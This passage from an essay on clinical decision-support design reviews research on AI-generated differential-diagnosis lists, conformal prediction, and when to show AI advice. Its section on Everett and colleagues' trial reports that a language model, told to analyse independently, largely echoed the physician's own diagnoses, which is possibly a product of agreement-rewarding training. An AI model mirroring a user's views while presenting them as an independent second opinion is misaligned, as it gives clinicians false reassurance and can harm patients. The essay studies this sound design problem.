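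This calculation is too optimistic. Riches and colleagues report that programs do worse on complex cases than on easy ones, and the complex cases are the ones doctors need help with. Suppose that 80 of a GP's next 100 patients have obvious diagnoses and 20 are puzzling. A program that covers 80% of the obvious cases and 30% of the puzzling ones has an overall coverage of 70%, but the GP would get most of the obvious ones right anyway. Using 30% in the formula instead of 70% shrinks the gain from 16 points to less than four. Designers should therefore measure coverage separately for the cases that doctors get wrong without help.

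The three accuracy figures are also uncertain. They come from a small study of fourth-year students that used a single symptom and a list of 17 diseases. The confidence intervals allow for a gain as low as 11 points from a good list and a loss as high as 15 points from a bad one, which would raise the break-even coverage from 19% to 58%. Qualified doctors should gain less than students, as they did when using a program in Friedman's study. The formula is still useful to a designer who can replace the Berlin figures with results from the people who will use the tool.

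### Language models as list-makers

Language models have raised coverage on hard cases. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE, a Google model tuned for diagnosis, on 302 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes these cases because they are difficult. Two clinicians read each case and each wrote a list of diagnoses unaided. One then revised their list using search engines and medical references, while the other could use these and also question AMIE.

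| Who made the list | Correct diagnosis in first place | Correct diagnosis in the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Clinicians with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

Clinicians using AMIE added the correct diagnosis in 73 cases and dropped it in 11. That ratio is much better than the two to one in Friedman's study, and better than the 37 to 12 among clinicians who only searched. The AMIE group's lists grew only from about six items to between seven and eight, so they didn't get this result by copying out ten suggestions.

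AMIE helped clinicians get the right disease onto their lists much more than it helped them rank it first. In first-place accuracy, clinicians with AMIE beat those with search by less than one point. They also did worse than AMIE alone on both measures, so they must have passed over some correct diagnoses or not asked the questions that would have brought them up. On average, they asked AMIE about three questions per case.

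Newer models probably have higher coverage than AMIE, but we can't tell from these cases how well any model would help the GP, because a written case includes the facts she failed to ask for. McDuff and colleagues call the cases diagnostic puzzles and warn against treating them as examples of ordinary practice.

A better model doesn't need a longer list. In *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*, Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues (2024) gave 75 hospital cases to two early OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 listed 30 diagnoses per case on average, and GPT-4 listed about 15. GPT-4 had the correct diagnosis among its first three in 42% of cases, compared with 24% for GPT-3.5, though with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

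### When the model is the one that closes early

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five language models on multiple-choice medical questions with the correct option removed. The models were allowed to abstain, but on average they chose a wrong answer about 70% of the time, ranging from 53% to 82% across the models and two question sets. Adding an instruction to abstain when uncertain lowered the average to 48%. Some of the Berlin students may have settled on a wrong answer in much the same way when the right diagnosis was missing from their list. The results also suggest that a second model would be an unreliable check on whether the first one's list is complete.

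Handler and colleagues also tested open-ended questions and found premature closure in 73% to 96% of replies to vague, low-risk complaints. But they define the term more broadly, as giving specific guidance when the model should have asked for more information, held back or sent the patient to a doctor. In one of their examples, a model scored badly for giving a patient with trembling hands a detailed list of possible causes and some interim advice. A GP might have found that reply useful. The multiple-choice results are therefore better evidence of narrowness than the open-ended ones, at least for a tool that doctors will use.

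In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026), 32 models worked through 20 complex cases of blood cancer and had to request each test result. All 32 scored lowest on differential reasoning, which is how well they weighed competing diagnoses. They averaged 44% on this and 67% on the diagnosis itself. Some of that gap may come from the marking. When the researchers graded the written reasoning of 17 of the models on a different scale, the differential diagnoses earned 89% of the available marks.

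The same study provides firmer evidence that the models stopped gathering information too early. They obtained 57% of the available information in the first round of each case but only 26% in the third, and models that obtained more information were more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.69). When the first diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, the final one was still not fully right in 66% of cases. The models differed widely in this, with Claude Opus 4.5 correcting all six of its early errors and the weakest model correcting one of 14.

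Models also differ in when they stop asking for information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested three recent models on 50 synthetic cases, with a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the evidence revealed. The models could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. At least two of them chose differently in 137 of the 200 situations. With three-quarters of the evidence, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis 92% of the time. With all of the evidence, Qwen 3.8 still asked for more information half the time. Switching models may therefore change how readily a tool settles on a diagnosis, even if the designer changes nothing else.

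### Joining lists and sampling again

One way to widen a list is to combine it with others. In *Effects of Combinational Use of Additional Differential Diagnostic Generators*, Harada, Tomiyama and colleagues (2023) studied 103 patients who came to a Japanese hospital's outpatient clinic and were hospitalized within 30 days. A program that questions patients on a tablet had listed ten diagnoses for each patient, and the list included the final diagnosis in 46% of cases. Two physicians then entered the same histories into two other programs, one of them Isabel, and the researchers merged the lists in three ways.

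Keeping every diagnosis from the three programs raised coverage to 65% but left up to 30 diagnoses to read. Keeping only those that all three gave cut coverage to 14%. A compromise gave each diagnosis one point for a first place, half a point for a second, a third of a point for a third and so on, then kept the ten with the highest totals. This list reached only 52%, partly because the scoring rewards agreement and so tends to discard the unusual suggestions that were the reason for adding more programs. An embolism that all three programs rank fourth earns 0.75 points and will probably stay on the list, but one that a single program ranks eighth earns 0.125 points and will probably drop out.

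Agreement between the programs also indicated how reliable a list was. When the first program's list shared no diagnoses with one of the others, it contained the right answer in 20% of cases, compared with 78% when it shared five. A tool could use low agreement to warn a GP that a list is unreliable. The study also shows that Isabel's 89% coverage doesn't hold in all conditions. With these patients, and counting only ten items, its coverage was 41%.

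A designer can get some of the same variety from one language model, because its answers usually vary from run to run. Suppose pulmonary embolism appears in 5% of a model's replies to the GP's notes. If the runs are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in 20 runs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and in 50 runs it is 92%. The pooled list will also include many other diagnoses that appear equally rarely, most of them wrong. And if the model has no chance of producing embolism from these notes, more runs won't help.

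### Letting the length vary

A sensible list would be short for a plain case and long for a puzzling one. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that does this. The designer chooses how often the list must contain the right answer, and the method works out how long each list has to be. The usual version, as Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, has four steps:

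1. Take *n* past patients with known diagnoses whose cases played no part in training the model.
2. For each one, find the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis, and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the model rated the truth as unlikely.
3. Arrange the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (*n* + 1) × (target coverage), rounded up. This is the threshold.
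4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose own score, again 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose there are nine past patients, with scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.58, 0.88 and 0.97, and the designer wants 80% coverage. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.88, and the list will include every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. For the man with chest pain, the model gives infection 0.62, embolism 0.14, muscle strain 0.13, inflammation around the heart 0.07 and a collapsed lung 0.04, so the GP sees the first three. If the model gives shingles a probability of 0.93 for another patient's rash, that patient's list has one item. Raising the target to 90% moves the threshold to 0.97, and the man's list grows to all five diagnoses.

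The method works because, if the new patient is the same sort of patient as the other nine, the score of his true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of ten positions among theirs. So it has at least an 80% chance of being no higher than their eighth-lowest score. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, although a poor model will need longer lists to reach the target.

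The guarantee covers patients on average, and Hullman and colleagues point out that it is sometimes mistaken in applied papers for a statement about the individual. If 90 of every 100 patients with this sort of pain have an infection and ten have a clot, a program that always lists infection and never lists a clot has 90% coverage, but it misses every clot, which could be fatal. Variants of the method can set a target for each group of patients, but they need more data. The guarantee also no longer holds if new patients differ from the old ones, as they might in a flu epidemic or at another hospital. The method also requires the true diagnoses of the old patients, and the GP's records wrongly list the man with the clot as having a chest infection.

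Language models are harder to calibrate because they don't choose from a fixed list of diseases. Researchers can instead ask the same question many times and use the frequency of each answer in place of a probability. *Mind the Gap* (2025) did this with clinical multiple-choice questions. With a coverage target of 90%, three models produced sets that contained the right option for between 85% and 95% of the diagnosis questions and averaged fewer than 1.5 options. But every question already included the right option. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) warns that in free text all the samples may be wrong, and then no threshold can put the right answer on the list. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) calls the resulting upper limit on coverage the matchability ceiling. If a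 model's samples contain the right diagnosis for 80% of patients, a designer can't get 95% coverage from them.

### What people do with such lists

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with 450 members of the public. Participants named objects in photographs that they saw for about a fifth of a second, identified emotions in online comments, or classified names in sentences. Some had no help, some saw the model's top three answers, and some saw a conformal set, which contained the right answer about as often as the top three did. In all three tasks, people answered more accurately with conformal sets than with the top three. In the emotion task, they got 59.1% right with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three. In a follow-up with slightly longer conformal sets, people got 56.9% right.

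The advantage was greatest when the set had only one label, which made it a recommendation rather than a choice of possibilities. So this trial supports showing people how sure the model is, but it gives less support to the idea that they gain from considering alternatives. With objects the model recognized poorly, such as bandages and buckets, people with conformal sets tended to do worse than people with no help.

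*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment with less favorable results. In it, 600 people labeled photographs with no help, the model's first answer, its top ten answers or a conformal set. On ordinary photographs, the conformal sets did no better than the other displays and sometimes did worse. They helped with photographs that the researchers had blurred or covered with artificial snow and frost, especially when the sets were small. Of the 25,000 ordinary photographs for which the researchers calculated sets, 1,179 had sets of more than 100 labels.

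Other researchers have gone further and prevented people from choosing an answer outside the list. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), 2,751 people sorted images into 16 categories. Those who had to pick from the set were more accurate than those who could also answer "other". This approach would be unsuitable for a diagnostic tool, because a GP who suspects a clot must be able to say so even if it is not on the list. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, point out that restricting people to the list can make someone wrong who would have been right alone, and they found a trade-off between average accuracy and this kind of harm.

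### What a long list costs

How much length matters depends on who is reading. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes two extreme users. One is an expert who always recognizes the right answer, so her accuracy equals the list's coverage. The other picks an item at random, so his accuracy is the coverage divided by the number of items. If one list has 17 diagnoses and 90% coverage, and another has three diagnoses and 70% coverage, the expert does better with the long list (90% accuracy instead of 70%) and the guesser does better with the short one (about 23% instead of 5%). The Berlin students, who got 75% of cases right when one of their 17 diagnoses was correct, were much closer to the expert. In the image-sorting experiment with 16 categories, people chose correctly more often from smaller sets, except when the images were very easy.

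A doctor also has to follow up the items she can't dismiss. If a GP tests for each of the 16 wrong diagnoses on a list of 17, and each test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. No sensible GP would order all those tests, but a long list encourages her to order more of them. The evidence on what doctors order is mixed. Riches and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians added at least one significant test in 9.3% of cases after consulting Isabel, and another in which a program reduced the number of unnecessary tests.

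Ranking by probability and cutting the list at a fixed point is therefore a poor way to save space. Muscle strain and embolism had nearly the same probability in the example, but overlooking a strain would only leave the man sore for a few days. Hullman and colleagues make the same point about a doctor looking at a skin photograph, who may be right to follow up a possible melanoma even when psoriasis is more likely. A designer can judge each diagnosis separately and include it if its probability, multiplied by the harm that catching it would prevent, outweighs the time and testing it will require. By that rule, an embolism belongs on the list at 2%, while a strain might not at 13%.

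### When every doctor has the same list

Doctors who work without a program make different mistakes, which gives patients some protection. Suppose each GP has a 40% chance of missing a certain disease, independently of other GPs. Two GPs who see the same patient separately will both miss it 16% of the time. If both consult a program that omits the disease and consider only the diagnoses on its list, they will both miss it, and the second opinion adds nothing. Because they agree, neither will have reason to suspect this.

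None of these studies measured how often this happens. In the Japanese hospital, the tablet program's list typically shared only two of its ten diagnoses with a list from one of the other programs, so a second GP using one of those would at least have read a different list. But all three programs worked from the same patient history, and if it didn't mention the calf, none of them could take the calf into account. Language models from different companies may have more in common than those programs did, since they learn from much of the same text. Braitsch and colleagues found similar failures across the 32 models they tested, but didn't check whether the models overlooked the same diseases.

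A shared omission is also easier to correct than a thousand separate ones. Once someone notices that the program never lists embolism for a patient with a fever, one correction reaches every GP who uses it. But somebody has to find out which patients had a disease that wasn't on their list, and the GP who sent the man home with an antibiotic may never hear what happened to him.

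## When to show the alternatives

A program could show the GP its list at several points while she sees the man with chest pain. It could make the list from his record and the words "chest pain" before she has asked him anything. It could show her the list only after she has typed her diagnosis, "lower respiratory tract infection". Or each could work from the same facts without seeing the other's answer, and the screen could then show both answers together.

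If the program lists its diagnoses first, the GP reads "pulmonary embolism" while she can still ask about the man's legs, and she doesn't have to realize that she needs help. But she may never form a view of her own, and the program has little information to use. If she records her diagnosis first, the program can use everything she has found, and her own view is on record. By then, though, she has a diagnosis to defend, and she has mostly collected the findings that it led her to look for. Two independent opinions are worth more than two opinions where one repeats the other, but they take longer to produce, and a language model's opinion is surprisingly hard to keep independent.

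Doctors disagree about this too. In a qualitative study of emergency physicians, summarized by the US patient safety website AHRQ PSNet, some thought machine-made lists at triage could reduce bias, while others thought they could introduce it.

### Before the questions or after the diagnosis

Kostopoulou and colleagues compared early and late lists using their nine simulated patients. They randomly assigned 297 GPs, including 30 trainees, to early support, late support or no support. The GPs read a short introduction to each patient and then asked any questions they liked, and a researcher on the phone sent the answers to their screens.

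GPs with early support saw the list of possible diagnoses before asking their first question. The list stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds, and they had to confirm that they had read it. They could call it back later. The researchers shuffled the order for each GP because people may ignore items at the bottom of a list. GPs with late support gave a diagnosis and a plan before seeing a list. They could then ask more questions or change their answer.

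Unaided GPs got 63% of the diagnoses right, compared with 69% for those with early support and 65% for those with late support. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.31 times as high with early support as without support (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). With late support they were 1.10 times as high (0.88 to 1.37), which is compatible with no effect. The six-point gain from early support amounts to one more correct diagnosis for about every 17 patients. GPs with early support didn't ask detectably more questions or take detectably longer.

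This is good evidence that an early list can help, but weaker evidence that early is better than late. Kostopoulou and colleagues compared each kind of support with none, and the ranges for early support (66% to 73%) and late support (62% to 70%) overlap. The lists also differed in content, because the late list left out diseases that the GP's questions had made unlikely, such as inflamed rib cartilage if she had already checked that pressing on the chest didn't hurt. And the early list always contained the right answer and the GPs had to look at it, but neither is guaranteed in a working program.

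Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2022) studied the same question in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, with 190 Canadian medical students, residents and practicing physicians. The study used Isabel and the eight easiest and eight hardest written cases from Friedman's study. Everyone began by listing possible diagnoses from the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The early group then consulted Isabel, revised the list, read the rest of the case and revised again. The late group read the rest of the case before consulting Isabel. The table gives the share of cases in which a person's list included the correct diagnosis.

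| Stage | Isabel early | Isabel late |
|---|---|---|
| First list, from the main complaint | 12% | 11% |
| Second list | 19%, after Isabel | 21%, after the full case |
| Final list | 25%, after the full case | 30%, after Isabel |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 7 points for early use of Isabel and 8 for late use (9 in the full results), and concludes that Isabel helped at either time. Each group did improve on its own previous list, but the final lists differed by 5 points (1 to 8) in favor of late use, so timing did matter. The late group's 21% is a rough estimate of what people achieve with the full case and no program. Compared with that, early use added about 4 points and late use 9. Early use lengthened people's lists more, by 2.3 diagnoses compared with 0.9, but many of the extra diagnoses were evidently wrong.

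This result is weaker because the trial had no control group that took a second look at the same information without Isabel, so some of each gain may come from the second look alone. The trial's prediction also seems to have changed. In the ISRCTN trial registry, the prediction was that early use would bring the most marked improvements. In the published paper, it was that early use would produce longer lists and late use would improve accuracy, which is what the trial found.

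The two trials conflict less than they seem to. Everyone in the Canadian trial eventually read the whole case, so an early list couldn't lead anyone to a fact they would otherwise have missed. The late list also drew on more information, whereas the GPs' early list contained the answer from the start. The outcomes also differed. Sibbald and colleagues point out that their participants were refining a list, while the GPs with late support had already proposed a diagnosis. A doctor can add "pulmonary embolism" to a list without removing anything, but the GP with late support had to give up "infection" to get the case right.

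An earlier test of Isabel, *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, also had people work out their own answer first. After consulting Isabel, they added at least one clinically important diagnosis in 94 of 751 case episodes (12.5%). They dropped no such diagnoses, but in 44 episodes they dropped an important test they had planned. So even a list shown after people have answered can lead them to drop part of a sound plan.

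### What an early list does to a doctor's thinking

An early list of alternatives ought to make a doctor less sure of her first idea, so that she asks more questions and judges the answers more fairly. Kourtidis and colleagues tested for each of these effects in their three experiments and, on the whole, didn't find them.

In one study, 194 family physicians named a diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. Some then saw a list of 18 or 23 suggestions. After all of them read ambiguous new information, certainty fell by 0.99 points among those who saw a list and 0.72 among those who didn't. Physicians changed their diagnosis 50% of the time with a list and 47% without. Chance could explain both differences, and some physicians complained that the list was long and confusing.

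For the second experiment, the researchers cut the list to 12 items and let 248 physicians request up to seven more facts, written to be nearly useless for choosing between diagnoses. Physicians with a list requested 4.4 facts on average and those without requested 4.2, again a difference that chance could explain. Physicians with a list also rated the facts as more favorable to their own diagnosis than those without did. This effect was statistically significant and the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

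Kourtidis and colleagues suspected that the physicians were looking for their own diagnosis on the list and feeling reassured when they found it. So they recruited a new group of physicians for a third experiment and removed the most likely diagnosis from the list. Among physicians who had named that diagnosis, 18.9% later changed their minds. In the second experiment, when it was on the list, only 9.4% had done so. With no list, the figure was 18.0%. Removing the diagnosis thus left physicians only about as open to alternatives as they would have been with no list.

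The gap between 9.4% and 18.9% is significant, but it compares people from two separate experiments. Certainty rose more when the physicians' own diagnosis was on the list (by 0.51 points, against 0.29 when it was missing), though that difference could be chance. Since the extra facts were nearly useless, sticking to the first diagnosis wasn't necessarily a mistake. The firmest finding in all three experiments was that physicians who were more certain at the start changed their diagnosis less often, with or without a list.

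These results are hard to reconcile with the gain in accuracy that Kostopoulou and colleagues found, which the same research group had since replicated in Greece and with actors playing patients. Kourtidis and colleagues offer several explanations. GPs in the earlier experiments could ask as many questions as they liked, about 19 per patient on average, and the researchers paid them for three hours' work. A short online exercise with seven facts on a menu may not have engaged people in the same way. Although the list of suggestions came early in the case, the physicians first had to state a diagnosis and a level of certainty, which may have committed them to both.

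The notes doctors wrote after seeing the actors are better evidence of how an early list helps. Kourtidis and colleagues describe a 2021 analysis in which unaided physicians mostly recorded observations related to their final diagnosis, while those with a list also recorded observations related to other possibilities. This would help the man with chest pain, because a doctor considering only an infection would have no reason to note anything about his calf.

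### Committing to an answer first

Researchers who study how people use advice normally ask for the person's own answer first. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the standard procedure, the judge-advisor system, in which a person makes a prediction, sees the advice and then makes a final decision. Researchers need the first answer so they can compare it with the final one and see how far the advice moved the person. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that this comparison can't show the effect of the advice when the first answer already matches the machine's.

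Some designers have people think about a problem before they see the AI's answer, hoping they will then notice when it is wrong. This is called a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts automatic acceptance and makes people think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such features with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to either answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

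When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were immediately shown its suggestion followed it 64% of the time and picked the right one 8% of the time. With a forcing function, they followed it 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. But people with no AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing functions recovered slightly less than half of the lost accuracy. Over all questions, including those where the AI was right, people did about equally well with forcing functions (57%) and without them (56%).

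These results pool the three features, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between them. The experiment therefore supports slowing people down in some way, but gives no particular reason to prefer having them answer first to a 30-second wait. A designer could still have people answer first to get a record of their own views.

Experts may respond differently from people recruited online, who have no professional judgment to defend. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results along with the image, and the other eight gave provisional answers first.

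When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its results from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing them. The gap came mainly from findings that posed no urgent threat to the dog. For critical findings, the rates were 67% and 65%, perhaps because the radiologists looked harder at those regardless of what the AI showed.

The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 judgments, and only 5% of those where they disagreed with the AI. They found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. When they spotted something the AI hadn't flagged, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion (6% against 11%). Answering first didn't detectably lengthen the work, partly because these radiologists spent so little time on the AI's results.

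Whether this stubbornness helps depends on who is right. On the findings that radiologists usually agree about, those who answered first did slightly better when the AI was wrong (66% correct against 62%) and slightly worse when it was right (94% against 96%), though the study was too small to be sure of either difference. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who answered first, 91% for the others and 94% for the AI alone. These scores are less impressive than they look, because only 7% of the possible findings were present and a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%. But if the AI really was the better reader, ignoring it usually made the radiologists less accurate.

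More recent experiments confirm that people are less likely to switch to an AI's answer when they are more confident in their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 answers, from 27 people, that initially differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of switching by 0.58, so someone with an even chance of switching would have had a 37% chance if she had been one point more confident.

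Committing to an answer doesn't always make people cling to it, however. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people recorded a number, saw advice and then gave a final number. The final forecasts fitted a weighted average:

final forecast = (1 − *w*) × own forecast + *w* × advice

People gave a weight *w* of 0.65 to advice from one AI and 0.55 to advice from another, the same as for a human expert. With a weight of 0.55, a person who first estimated 100 and was advised 200 would end at 155. Forecasters can compromise like this without admitting they were wrong. The GP can't prescribe for something halfway between an infection and a clot, but she can keep both on a list.

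*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing functions didn't reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need them most.

### A trial that ran both orders

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried to get separate opinions and then compare them. They instructed GPT-4 to analyze a case independently, compare its analysis with the clinician's, point out where they disagreed and comment on each diagnosis. The clinician could then discuss the case with GPT-4.

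Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The researchers randomly assigned each session of up to five physicians to one of two groups. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians gave the model the case and read its analysis before writing their own. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical references. They then pasted the case and their answers into the model, read its reply, and revised or kept their answers.

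Two graders scored each answer out of 19 without knowing where it came from. They gave points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The percentages below are shares of these points, so a score of 85% doesn't mean 85% of the diagnoses were correct.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
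| Clinicians with AI second | 82% |
| Clinicians with AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% or 90% |

For the AI alone, the paper reports a score of 87% in the results section and 90% in the abstract, which is probably the discussion's median of 89.5%, rounded. Both figures come from 30 of the model's replies, five for each case. Neither differs significantly from the clinicians' scores with AI, so there is no sign that the clinicians improved on the model in these cases. But the cases supplied all the facts in writing, so they didn't test fact-gathering, where a clinician has most to add.

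The 75% is the AI-second physicians' own score before they saw the model's reply, so some of their rise to 82% could come from looking at the case again. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (−1.7 to 7.6). The trial had enough cases to detect a ten-point difference, but not a three-point one.

The order did matter for what Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions, meaning the final diagnosis and the next steps. The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these than the AI-second group (1.1 to 16). The AI-second physicians also improved on their own first answers by 14.9 percentage points. Their scores, out of four, rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, by one point in 11 of those cases and by two in the other. The paper reports no change in another 83 cases, but these counts add up to 147, and the group had 146 cases.

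Scores rose in four cases for every one in which they fell, which is a good result and shows that physicians who have committed to an answer will still change it. But scores fell in 12 cases (8%), and the paper doesn't report how serious those declines would have been for a patient. A third of the AI-second physicians (14 of 43) asked the model nothing beyond the required step, compared with 3 of 27 in the AI-first group, yet all 14 changed something in their answers after reading its reply. More than 95% of both groups agreed that the model's recommendations had made them more confident, which is less reassuring given that some scores fell.

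Taken alone, these results favor letting the AI go first, but the orders differed in the model's input as well as in what the physicians had seen.

### When the program repeats the doctor

The person running the sessions noticed that the model's supposedly independent analysis in the AI-second group often resembled what the physician had just typed. Everett and colleagues checked this in 58 encounters, 29 from each group, covering two of the six cases. They compared the model's list of diagnoses with the three that an AI-second physician had first written for the same case. All three appeared on the model's list in 48% of encounters when it had received the physician's answers, and in 3% when it had received only the case. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

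The 3% is the overlap to expect when a physician and a model consider the same patient separately. Everett and colleagues attribute the excess to the model anchoring on the physician's answers. They had told it to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's. But the physician's three diagnoses were in the same message as the case, and a language model generates its reply from all the text it receives, including text it is told to set aside. Training may add to the problem, because developers often train models on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

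The check is limited because the researchers thought of it after seeing the transcripts, it covers only two cases, and they used another language model to decide which diagnoses matched. The gap between 48% and 3% is too large to attribute to chance, but the rate could be quite different for other cases or for a current model.

The model listed five diagnoses. If three of them are the physician's own, only two can be new to her, and the list does much less to widen her thinking. This could also explain why the AI-first group made better decisions. Its physicians read an analysis that nobody had influenced, while many in the AI-second group read one shaped by their own answers. The trial can't separate this influence from the effect of timing, so it doesn't show that physicians do better when they see the AI's answer before forming their own.

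The repeated diagnoses also look like a second opinion. Suppose the GP thinks the odds are 9 to 1 in favor of infection over a clot. An independent program puts infection first for 80% of patients with an infection and 40% of those with a clot, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds rise to 18 to 1, and her confidence can reasonably rise from 90% to about 95%. Now suppose she types "infection" and the program puts it first for 95% of patients with an infection and 90% of those with a clot. The ratio is barely above 1, so her confidence should stay at about 90%. But the two screens look identical, so she can't tell which kind of agreement she is seeing.

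*Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI's recommendations about patients more, and accepted them more often, when these matched their own judgment. The physicians in Kourtidis and colleagues' study seem to have been reassured by a fixed list that took no account of what they thought. A list that copies their diagnoses would reassure them far more often.

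A program that listens to the consultation can pick up the doctor's view without anyone typing it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested one that transcribes the conversation and shows questions to ask and a list of diagnoses that changes throughout. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. Their final three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the program and 62.3% without it. The paper lists the program's maker as an author affiliation.

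When the program's leading suggestion was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis agreed with it 55.8% of the time if they could see it, and 38.8% of the time in unaided consultations, where the program ran in the background. The difference may reflect some deference to the program, but it could also be chance. Physicians and program were working from the same conversation, so the same missing facts could mislead both, unless the program's suggested questions brought those facts out.

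### A procedure for keeping the opinions apart

If a tool can interrupt the GP only once, the best moment depends on whether she can still gather evidence. With the patient in front of her, she should see the list before she begins her questions. A specialist reading a complete file gains more from a late check, as the participants in the Canadian trial did. A GP's tool could reasonably show a list at both points, since the early one helps her decide what to ask and the late one can use what she found. Participants in the Canadian trial spent about a minute and a half with Isabel when they used it early and about three minutes when they used it late.

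In either case, the tool should record the person's view first and keep it from the machine until the machine's list is finished. Writing down a view can make the person more committed to it. Asking for two or three possibilities, without a rating of certainty, should reduce this risk because the doctor then has no single answer to defend. No trial described here has tested the whole sequence below, but each step addresses a problem found in at least one of them.

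1. Before the visit, the program makes a list from the patient's record and the reason for the visit, and saves it without showing it. The GP hasn't entered a view yet, so the program has nothing to copy.
2. The GP reads the same information and types the possibilities she has in mind. For the man with chest pain, she might put "infection, muscle strain".
3. The screen shows the program's list, with the diagnoses she didn't think of separate from the ones she did. Finding "infection" there is then less likely to reassure her, and "pulmonary embolism" is harder to miss.
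4. She questions and examines the patient, then enters her findings in one field and her diagnosis in another.
5. The program makes a second list from the findings alone, in a new session that contains neither her diagnosis nor her earlier possibilities. The designer also has to remove indirect clues, such as "probable chest infection" in the notes or the antibiotic she is about to prescribe. Telling the model to ignore them isn't enough.
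6. Once the program has saved that list, a separate step compares it with her diagnosis and shows her where they differ. She can ask another question, change her diagnosis or keep it, and the tool stores her answers from before and after.

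## What to show with each alternative

Suppose the program is about to show the GP a list of possible diagnoses that includes infection, pulmonary embolism and muscle strain. The designer has to decide what to print beside each name. If the list shows only names, the GP has to weigh the possibilities without help. Any further information will help her weigh them, but it may also steer her toward one of them.

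### How a list becomes a recommendation

The order of a list matters even when nobody intends it as advice. In *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), 32 professional pilots decided where to divert a simulated airliner. In one scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea. Eight of the pilots had a table of airports sorted by flying time, with no AI ranking, and six of them considered only the airport at the top. This was reasonable because speed mattered most. But a GP who reads a list of diagnoses in the same way will consider only the first one.

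In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) warns that probabilities, though they help people narrow down the options, may fix attention on the most likely one, much as a recommendation does. He suggests highlighting every option whose probability is close enough to the highest, and perhaps hiding the numbers. However, with infection at 62% and embolism at 14%, a strict cutoff would exclude the embolism.

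A language model can also turn one alternative into a recommendation by arguing persuasively for it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 71% unaided to 83% with a language model. When the model was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its advice 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. But they resisted wrong advice 92% of the time without a citation and only 35% with one. The cited and uncited answers may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not fully explain these gaps. Still, designers shouldn't assume that adding references will make doctors more critical.

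### The person proposes and the machine gives evidence

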